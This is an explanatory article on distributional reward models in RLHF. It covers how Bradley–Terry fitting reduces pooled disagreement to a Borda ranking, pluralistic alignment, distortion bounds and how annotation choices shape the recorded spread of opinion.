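# Distributional reward models: predicting the spread of opinion across a population

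## Reward models and the spread of human judgments

A reward model is a program, usually built on a language model, that learns from human judgments to score the answers of another language model, called the policy model. Developers train chatbots on these scores because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. A standard reward model gives each answer a single number, even where people disagree about it. A distributional reward model instead predicts how people's judgments of an answer are spread, by giving the answer a probability distribution over scores.

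### From judgments to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it on example answers until it follows instructions. Then they collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and use the reward model to further train the instruction-following model, called the policy model.

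To collect preferences, a developer shows an annotator a prompt with two answers. The annotator compares them, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but Lambert notes that they still reduced the ratings to a choice of A or B before training. Chat products also gather thumbs up and thumbs down from ordinary users. Professional workforces do most of the judging for the most popular models. Lambert gives an example of a smaller contract that costs about half a million dollars, and many teams avoid the expense by having an AI model judge instead. In parts of mathematics, a program can check which answer is correct. Human judgment matters most where no such check exists, and people may well differ in those cases.

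Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. On this assumption, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1.

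Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the formula with an imaginary case. A company builds a chatbot to help American high school students apply to college. It asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose the answer that omits the grant scores 2.4 and the answer that mentions it scores 1.0. The difference is 1.4, and 1/(1 + e^−1.4) is about 0.80, so the model predicts that the answer without the grant will win 80% of comparisons. Scores of 12.4 and 11.0 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

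Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. For each recorded comparison, the training algorithm computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.22 when the annotator picks the answer without the grant and 1.62 when the annotator picks the other. The algorithm then adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. If annotators prefer one answer in 80 of 100 comparisons, the average penalty is lowest when that answer's score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39.

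In the last stage the policy model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy model toward answers that score well. Pushed too hard, this produces strange text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

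where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy model and π_ref the model it started from. The second term measures how far the two models' output probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets how much that costs. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy model on the comparisons directly. The term preference tuning covers both routes.

The college chatbot now gets a higher score for leaving out the grant with every student, because the score doesn't record who would have chosen differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that most users gain very little from the omission, while low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

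### Disagreement, inconsistency and missing data

The 80% in this example could reflect disagreement between users or inconsistency within each user. In the first case, four-fifths of the users might come from well-off families and always choose the answer without the grant, while the rest always choose the answer with it. In the second, all the users might be alike, each choosing the answer without the grant four times out of five, depending on mood and attention. If each person judges only once, both cases produce the same data, and a Bradley–Terry model fits the same gap of 1.39 to both.

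Asking the same people again would distinguish a divided population from a wavering one. In the divided population, everyone repeats their earlier choice. In the wavering population, each person picks the more popular answer 80% of the time, so two choices by the same person match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give better answers when they remember their users, includes a small test of this kind. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, which is also 68%, by coincidence. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a small sample, and the 29 "slightly better" pairs are too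 few to distinguish 58.6% from chance. Still, it would be rash to read every split vote as a clash of values, because some voters might choose differently if asked again.

Missing data is a different problem, because the uncertainty lies in the model rather than in the people. If only ten users have compared the two answers and eight prefer the one without the grant, the true share could easily be anywhere from 50% to 95%. After 10,000 users, it is known to within about one percentage point. With unlimited data this uncertainty disappears, provided that the judgments cover the sort of answer in question and the model is flexible enough to fit them. A million judgments about recipes, for example, would settle little about college aid. If the true share is 80%, the estimate stays near 80% rather than rising to 100%, because more judgments measure disagreement and inconsistency more exactly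 without reducing them. For this reason, Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their distributional model need not settle on a single score per answer even with infinite data.

Disagreement can also shrink if the reward model receives more information about each judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, and any random mistakes they made. If the company recorded family income and gave it to the reward model as an input, the divided population would separate into two unanimous groups, while the wavering population would look the same as before.

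Papers on reward models often distinguish only between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data would not remove. The aleatoric category therefore combines disagreement among annotators with inconsistency. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to inconsistent labeling and simulates it by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in training pairs. This imitates careless annotators reasonably well, but it poorly imitates annotators with opposed interests. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures how much several annotators' ratings differ, but treats the ratings as noisy samples of one reward, so a low-income student's preference for hearing about the grant would count as measurement error.

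Researchers usually detect missing data with an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points. Where the models' scores diverge, the data are probably thin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, shows why this divergence doesn't measure human disagreement under the Bradley–Terry assumption. Each response's score is a fixed number, and all the randomness in people's choices enters when two responses are compared. If people split 80–20 between two responses, ten reward models fitted to a million of their votes would agree almost perfectly that the scores differ by 1.39.

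To represent human disagreement, a reward model has to let an answer's score vary. *RewardUQ* also describes an alternative that draws each answer's score from a bell curve with its own mean and width. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds on a model of this type and uses data in which several annotators judged each pair.

### What to learn from many people

A developer with judgments from many people could fit a separate reward model to each person. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) discuss this approach as a jury, with one model per juror. It preserves both the opinions and the identities of those who hold them. However, a precise model of each juror may need a great many judgments from that juror. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had only 821 usable judgments from 87 people, or about nine each, so its reward model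 learns one set of weights for everybody and takes each user's stored memories as an input.

The standard choice is a single consensus model for everyone. It yields one ranking of answers, which is convenient for training but discards how large the minority is and who belongs to it. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists the factors combined in the single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Despite its name, a consensus model does not require anyone to have agreed. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that a training loss acts as an unstated rule for combining preferences. For Bradley–Terry, the rule is the Borda count, which ranks an answer by how often people prefer it to the other answers on average.

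A distributional model falls between these two. It records that four-fifths of users would rather not read about the grant and that one-fifth would, but not that the one-fifth are the low-income students, so the chatbot cannot use it to choose an answer for the student now typing. If half the population likes one answer and half likes another, separate distributions for the two answers also do not show whether the same half likes both.

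A developer who has a good model of every person in a representative sample can count their predicted judgments to get the distribution, then average it to get a single score. Neither step can be reversed, so the distribution can't show what each person thinks. But predicting it directly takes several judgments per kind of answer rather than hundreds per person, and nobody has to be identified. The case for the distribution is strongest when the size of a minority matters to the decision and data on individuals are too scarce or too sensitive to use.

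### Distributions of scores and distributions of answers

The distributions so far have been of scores for a given answer, but a policy model can also have a distribution, which is the proportions in which it gives different answers to a question. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trains a policy model to match the proportions in human answers. One question, from a Pew Research Center survey, was what priority the US federal government should give to increasing spending on education. Among respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". A policy model that matched these proportions exactly would answer "a top priority" in about 538 of 1,000 separate conversations and "should not be done" in about 39.

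Given a finished answer, such as a paragraph in favor of higher spending, a distributional reward model predicts how many people would rate it highly and how many would rate it poorly. This distribution of ratings does not determine the distribution of opinions people would express themselves, or vice versa. For example, nearly everyone might rate a careful summary of both sides highly, although hardly anyone would give it as their own opinion. Using a distributional reward model also does not automatically produce a policy model with varied answers. If the developer trains on the average of each predicted distribution, the training signal is again one number per answer.

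Sorensen and colleagues call the aim of matching a population's answers distributional pluralism. They define a model as distributionally pluralistic for a group of people if, for any prompt, it is as likely to produce each response as that group is. They also describe two other ways a model might serve people who disagree.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of views that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, and someone must decide which answers qualify. On education spending, such a model would explain the case for making it a top priority and the case for ranking it lower. *Overton Pluralistic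 Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to respond this way. These responses preserve the range of opinion but not necessarily the proportions, so a view that 8% hold may get as much space as one that 54% hold. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from a perspective it is told to take, such as that of a culture, a school of philosophy or a political outlook. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also classes personalization as steerable pluralism, including reward models fitted to individual users. The developer has to choose which perspectives to allow, and using a broad label such as a nationality can reduce people to a stereotype.

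Distributional pluralism suits work in which the model stands in for a population, such as testing a survey before fielding it. It suits customer support badly, because the operator wants the same answer every time. Even where varied answers are acceptable, a person who asks once gets one opinion chosen at random and doesn't learn how common each opinion is. The model would also give harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first rules out unreasonable answers. In tests by Sorensen and colleagues, preference tuning appeared to move most models further from distributional pluralism. The researchers leave open which population a general-purpose chatbot should match, and add that for many open-ended questions there may be no data on how often people give each answer.

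## What a single score does with disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under assumptions that matter in practice, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled judgments produces a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count. This ranking can fail to reflect a minority's strong interest in a topic such as the Pell Grant.

### The Borda theorem

Let u(a, z) be the utility of answer a in hidden context z, meaning how good the answer is for the person judging it, in their circumstances at that moment. In each context the annotator picks the answer with the higher utility, and flips a coin if the two are equal. With z hidden, the reward model can learn only the share of judgments that favor a over b:

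$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

The Borda count of an answer is its average share against all n answers under consideration, counting a comparison with itself as a tie:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

According to the theorem, the fitted model scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited judgments, with every pair of answers compared equally often. It also assumes that training can give each answer any score without affecting the others, as if the reward model were a table with one entry per answer.

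The proof starts from the point where the training penalty is lowest. There, a small change to any one score makes no difference to the penalty, which gives one equation for each answer:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The right side is the number of wins that answer *a* would average if it met every answer once, and the left side is the number the model predicts. Training therefore gets each answer's overall win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. For every answer, the left side is the same increasing function of its score, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this short version of the argument and traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

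Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation with answers numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility equaled its number. Answers from 0.8 upward were divisive. Their utility was twice their number in half of all contexts and zero in the rest, so mean utility still equaled the number and was highest for answer 1. The Borda count instead peaks at about 0.9 for answers just below 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at 0.8, because the divisive answers come last in half of all contexts. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

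### Strength of preference

Suppose that seeing grant information lowers utility by one unit for the 80% of the chatbot's users who find it clutter, and raises it by ten units for the other 20%, who learn from it how to pay for college. The mean effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so showing the information makes users better off on average. But only 20% of users choose the answer that shows it, so that answer's fitted score is again about 1.39 lower than the other answer's.

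The gap would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 units. If they gained only three, the mean effect would be −0.2, and leaving the grant out would be better on average. The comparisons are identical in all these cases, so no method, Bradley–Terry or otherwise, can in general recover mean utility from comparisons alone.

With more than two answers, the Borda count does reflect something like how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals an average percentile, which is the share of all answers that a person likes less than the one in question, counting ties as half, averaged over people. An answer that rises from tenth place to first in someone's ranking gains more than one that rises from second to first. But everyone's opinions are put on the same scale from 0 to 1, however much they care. This prevents a few people with extreme preferences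 from dominating the result, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous, but in the grant case it works against the people with the most at stake.

### The other answers in the comparison

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 60% of the vote against each of the others, so its shares add up to 1.2. Answer B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its shares add up to 1.4. B therefore gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A.

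Solving the equations for this case puts B's score 0.31 above A's and A's score 1.24 above C's. The fitted model then makes the following predictions:

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every answer's total right but predicts the wrong winner between A and B. No three scores can fit all three shares, because the 60–40 splits put B and C equally far below A, while the unanimous vote puts B far above C. If the developer removes C, only the 60–40 vote between A and B remains, and A gets the higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with five people choosing a favorite color, to argue that the Borda result is counterintuitive.

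Ranking B above A isn't obviously wrong, though, because 40% of people put A last and nobody puts B last. B has the higher mean utility if A's supporters find it nearly as good as A, but A has the higher mean utility if they find B nearly worthless and B's supporters don't much mind A. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over narrower majority support, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers.

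The influence of C is harder to defend. C is in a chatbot's training data because a language model happened to write it. Language models also produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and these change the totals too. If the set included three paraphrases of A that people like exactly as much as A, A would lead B by 2.7 to 2.6, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

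Two departures from the theorem's assumptions are common. The first is that developers often replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that the model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is called Copeland's rule. This would put A first with two wins, but it would treat a 60–40 vote like a unanimous one. The second is that real reward models compute every score from shared parameters instead of storing each one separately in a table, so raising one answer's score can raise or lower others. For reward models that are linear in fixed features, Halpern and colleagues report a proof that training can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which the Borda count never does.

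### When the scores do follow mean utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the fitted ranking matches the ranking by mean utility. They treat the difference between an answer's utility in a particular context and its mean utility as noise. This noise must be independent from answer to answer and have the same distribution for every answer. A mild technical condition also rules out odd distributions, but normal and uniform noise both satisfy it. If one answer has a higher mean than another, it then wins more than half of their direct comparisons and does at least as well as the other against any remaining answer, so its Borda count is higher.

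Slips of attention might meet this condition, but differences in values generally don't. In the grant example, the answer without the grant is worth the same to everyone, so its noise is zero. For the answer with the grant, the noise is −2.2 for 80% of users and +8.8 for the rest. Independence would probably fail too if there were several answers about college aid, because a student who values the information in one answer is likely to value it in the next.

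A fitted model can fail to rank answers by mean utility even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher mean in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which 60% of people value answer X at 10 and the rest at 0, 90% value answer Y at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values answer Z at 2. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority preferences follow the same order. The fitted model still puts Y first, because the shares of people who prefer Y to X (40%) and to Z (90%) add up to 1.3, while X's shares (60% against each) add up to 1.2.

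### The incentive to misreport

Under Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they like better by lying about their preferences. If the 60% who rank A, B, C claim to rank C above B, A's total stays at 1.2 while B's falls from 1.4 to 0.8, and A wins. Slightly more than 20% of all annotators would be enough to make A win this way. If the full 60% do it, C, which is nobody's first choice, also overtakes B.

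This requires some knowledge of how others will vote. An and Du add that contributors who understand the rule can also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. A paid worker judging recipes has little reason to try either tactic, but a campaign group rating a chatbot's answers about abortion might have more.

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies such procedures for choices between two answers, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the answers' features. One holds a separate majority vote on each choice. Exaggerating doesn't help, because the vote ignores strength of preference, but this also leaves the low-income students outvoted. Another is random dictatorship, which draws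 one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Lying doesn't help, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then reporting truthfully is best for them. With the three answers above, repeated draws would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%. This is distributional pluralism, at least if each person would always give their favorite answer.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee, that labelers can gain from misreporting only up to a fixed limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe its method as taking a median of separately fitted models, so that no single labeler can change the result much.

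### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, still follows the Borda count. The ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before training ranks answers by their average win rate. This result assumes unlimited data, a policy model flexible enough to reach the optimum, and a population of several types of user, each with its own reward function and noisy choices. Pairs no longer have to be sampled uniformly, but an answer's win rate is now an average over whatever rivals the developer sampled.

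The answer DPO favors can depend on which other answers each one is compared with. In one example, two equally common types of user judge three answers. The first type gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward. DPO favors it if the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers but switches to the first answer if the third makes up 4%, and collecting more data would not help.

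Shirali and colleagues tested how common this is on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each option from how often its members chose it, and calculated Borda rankings from those estimates. Changing how often the options appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the probability from some options to others was enough. Nobody in the surveys compared two options, so these figures depend on the formula that turns answer shares into rewards. They also come from a deliberate search for changes that would alter the rankings, so an ordinary difference between datasets would presumably reorder fewer questions.

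Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across user types as the proper target, and ask what a developer would have to know to reach it. If pairs of judgments come from the same annotator, the developer can estimate how much users differ and partly correct DPO. If every type of user judges every pair, exact recovery is possible in principle, by training only on the pairs where all types agree. When each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model, the odds of agreeing on a rather than b are

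$$\prod_u e^{r_u(a) - r_u(b)} = e^{\sum_u (r_u(a) - r_u(b))}$$

and the exponent is the number of types multiplied by the average difference in reward.

Suppose five equally large groups of users judge the grant answer. Four groups lose one unit from it and one gains ten. The sum is +6, so when all five agree, the odds are about 400 to 1 that they favor showing the grant. But they agree in only about one comparison in 190. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that recovers the average must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. They suggest fitting a reward model to each group and averaging the results instead, which uses all the data but requires knowing which group each user belongs to.

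In a test with Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, training on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers simulated three types of user, who differed only in the length of text they liked. To get unanimous labels, they redrew the three judgments for each pair until all three matched, which would be expensive with real people.

### How much average utility is at stake

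The counterexamples show that using a single score can lead to the wrong answer, but not how bad the mistake can be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility that the trained policy reaches, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

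The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows an individual Bradley–Terry model, choosing a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))). Here η measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. At η = 10, a user with a utility gap of 1 almost always picks the better answer, while a user with a gap of 0.1 does so 73% of the time. Inconsistent choices therefore give some information about strength of preference, which would be missing if each user always made the same choice between two answers.

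The grant example fits this setting if showing the grant is worth 1 to low-income students, omitting it is worth 0.1 to the others, and everything else is worth 0. The share of votes for showing it rises from 20% to about 41.5%, because many of the others now choose it by mistake. The single-score model still leaves the grant out, because that share is less than half. Average utility is then 0.08, while showing the grant would give 0.20, which is 2.5 times as much.

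Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, which is 5 when η is 10. RLHF's distortion lies between roughly η and a multiple of η² when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it can grow exponentially in η when that movement is limited.

The exponential case has three answers, and nearly all comparisons involve answer c. A large majority likes c best and values a slightly, while a tiny minority likes only b. Fitting a single score to these comparisons loses accuracy on the rare ones between a and b in order to fit the common ones better, and b ends up scored above a. The starting model almost never writes c, and the limit keeps the trained model from moving far toward it. Training therefore puts nearly all the probability on b, the answer that only the tiny minority likes.

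Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. They keep the assumption of individual Bradley–Terry users and analyze a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a limited range. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly as ηB, where B limits how far apart the two distributions of answers are on a logarithmic scale. If the two distributions are the same, distortion is at most proportional to η, the best possible rate. They conclude in the paper's lay summary that RLHF does not usually break down just because users differ. A developer can keep the mismatch small by asking people to compare answers sampled from the starting model, rather than reusing comparisons of another model's answers.

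This result limits the worst case, but it still allows the low-income students' loss. Their ratio of 2.5 is well within the factor of 5, which is the best guarantee any method can give. The result also depends on people becoming less consistent as their preferences weaken, in the way the logistic curve describes. As η grows and choices become fully consistent, the guarantee becomes worthless. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, but ten people are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

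An average over the whole population can also hide a badly served group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible guarantee to many overlapping groups by letting the policy depend on the user's groups. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that served everyone from the same distribution. The policy needs each user's group memberships as input, so a college chatbot could use this method only if it had some information about the student's income.

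## Collecting judgments that record disagreement

A reward model can learn how judgments are spread only if the training data preserve individual judgments. In many datasets, one person judges each pair of answers, or several people do and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. Collecting more judgments costs money, and the developer must decide how many people to ask, what to ask them, and which people to recruit.

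### How often people disagree, and about what

For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators who could call the answers tied or call one slightly or significantly better. Two of the four were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of preference strength. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who scored both answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

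HelpSteer2's original release left out much of the disagreement among annotators. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports collecting up to five annotations per sample but keeping only the three that agreed most. If annotators had been choosing between two answers, this rule would have made every five-person vote look unanimous, because at least three of any five people must pick the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if the annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Such rates depend heavily on the definition of disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025)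 counted any difference between ratings on a five-point scale as disagreement and found it in 85% of cases.

To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
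| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers worked with only 50 to 100 pairs per dataset at a time, so the larger percentages could easily be off by five points or more. Still, length is clearly the most common cause of disagreement, and most other disagreements concern format, taste and prompts that people read differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

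Few of these disagreements are about values, though the ones over refusals come closest. For example, one MultiPref user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer listed some while the other said that none were acceptable. HelpSteer2 has hardly any cases like this. A reward model trained on these data would mostly learn how people differ over long answers and bullet points, which is useful for a chatbot but wouldn't help much in predicting how they differ over abortion. Annotators also disagree because some make errors. If one annotator notices a false statement and another misses it, a developer probably doesn't want the model to treat both judgments as equally good.

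### How many people to ask

Suppose a share p of the population prefers answer A, and a developer asks m people chosen at random. The share among those m people varies from sample to sample, with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. For an even split, it is √(0.25/4), or 25 percentage points, with four annotators and 5 points with 100. Four annotators would all agree on one in eight evenly split pairs, and on 41% of pairs where the population splits 80–20. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) describes this problem in safety ratings of conversations. For about a quarter of the conversations, similar numbers of raters said "safe" and "unsafe", and the usual three to five raters could easily have missed that disagreement.

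However, a reward model can combine judgments from different pairs. If 1,000 people each judge a different pair, and every pair sets a long answer against a short one, the model can learn that 60% of people prefer the short answer, with a standard error of only 1.5 percentage points. This works if the pairs are alike in ways the model can detect. If the true share were 90% for half the pairs and 30% for the other half, and the model couldn't distinguish the halves, it would predict 60% for all of them.

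A model can learn the share of people who choose A from single votes because some training penalties are lowest, on average, when the model predicts the true share. One is the squared difference between the predicted probability p of A and the vote, which counts as 1 for A and 0 for B. If 80% of people choose A, the average penalty is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p². It is 0.20 for a model that predicts A with certainty and reaches its minimum of 0.16 at p = 0.8. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that training on individual votes matched training on the shares when many votes per example were available.

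A fixed budget can therefore buy a few judgments on many pairs or many judgments on a few. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to predict preference shares from either 50,000 pairs with one label each or 5,000 pairs with ten. One model's mean squared error was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten. But the two versions also used different training methods, and a second model, with a logarithmic penalty, did slightly worse with single labels than with ten. All the labels came from an AI model playing randomly chosen personas, so human judgments might give a different result. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that having human raters rate a set of documents once gave more stable results than having them rate half as many twice, but its aim was to rank systems rather than predict disagreement.

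In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) argues for asking more people about each item. Kohli used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on random subsets of these judgments. Ten annotators per item gave 87–95% of the improvement in matching the share of people who chose each answer, but it took 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagreed about most. The number of items stayed the same, so more annotators also meant more data. Kohli doesn't expect the exact thresholds to hold elsewhere.

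The formula for the standard error also assumes that each judgment comes from a different, randomly chosen person, but MultiPref's 227 annotators made about 184 judgments each. If these annotators like long answers more than the public does, collecting more pairs from them won't correct the error. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for how the same raters behave across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100, by one measure, for a dataset of chatbot safety ratings.

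### Ratings, ties and strength

Comparisons are easy to make but, as the grant example showed, they can hide how much an answer matters to someone. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings instead. 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier scores. A researcher can turn ratings into rankings, but not the reverse. However, a slider takes more thought than a comparison and gives noisier results, and one person's 70 may be another's 50.

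Asking people to rate models rather than rank them can change which model comes out as their favorite. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later to talk to four models side by side, then rate and rank them. Participants' highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one in only 68.8% of trials. Guessing would give 25%, so the two measures largely agree, but the favorite differed between formats in nearly a third of trials.

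Ties raise a similar problem. They make up about 26% of MultiPref's judgments, and *ResponseRank* drops them from both training and testing. Suppose that 60 of 100 people call two answers equal, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B. Without the ties, 75% appear to prefer A, although only 30 of the 100 chose it. A single tie button also doesn't show whether the annotator found both answers excellent, found both useless, or couldn't tell which was better.

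Recording how strong each preference is lets a developer separate firm preferences from weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained its reward model on only the 291 of its 821 judgments marked "much better", because the "slightly better" judgments were unreliable when people repeated them. This filter removes inconsistency but also makes people look more decided than they are, so a model of the whole spread of opinion should probably keep the weak preferences and their labels.

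Ali and colleagues tested how some of these choices affect the final chatbot. They asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained models to be less toxic. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a binary one. Some of this may reflect the amount of data, because majority voting turns about three ratings per answer into one and the binary version left out neutral ratings. The experiment measured toxicity and did not test whether the models had learned the spread of opinion.

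### Whose opinions the data describe

A distribution learned from annotators describes those annotators, but developers usually want to know about users or the public. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so the balance of men and women among the annotators affects the result. Agreement within each group was also low, however, so matching annotators to the population on such traits would leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

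PRISM includes samples of about 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom, roughly matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The full dataset leans toward white, Western and educated people, and all participants speak English. Participants wrote their own prompts, so PRISM rarely contains several people's judgments of the same answer. It clearly shows, however, that results depend on who is sampled. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated letting groups of participants choose one model for everybody, and found that groups of only men or only white people tended to choose models that served others less well. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of the US sample.

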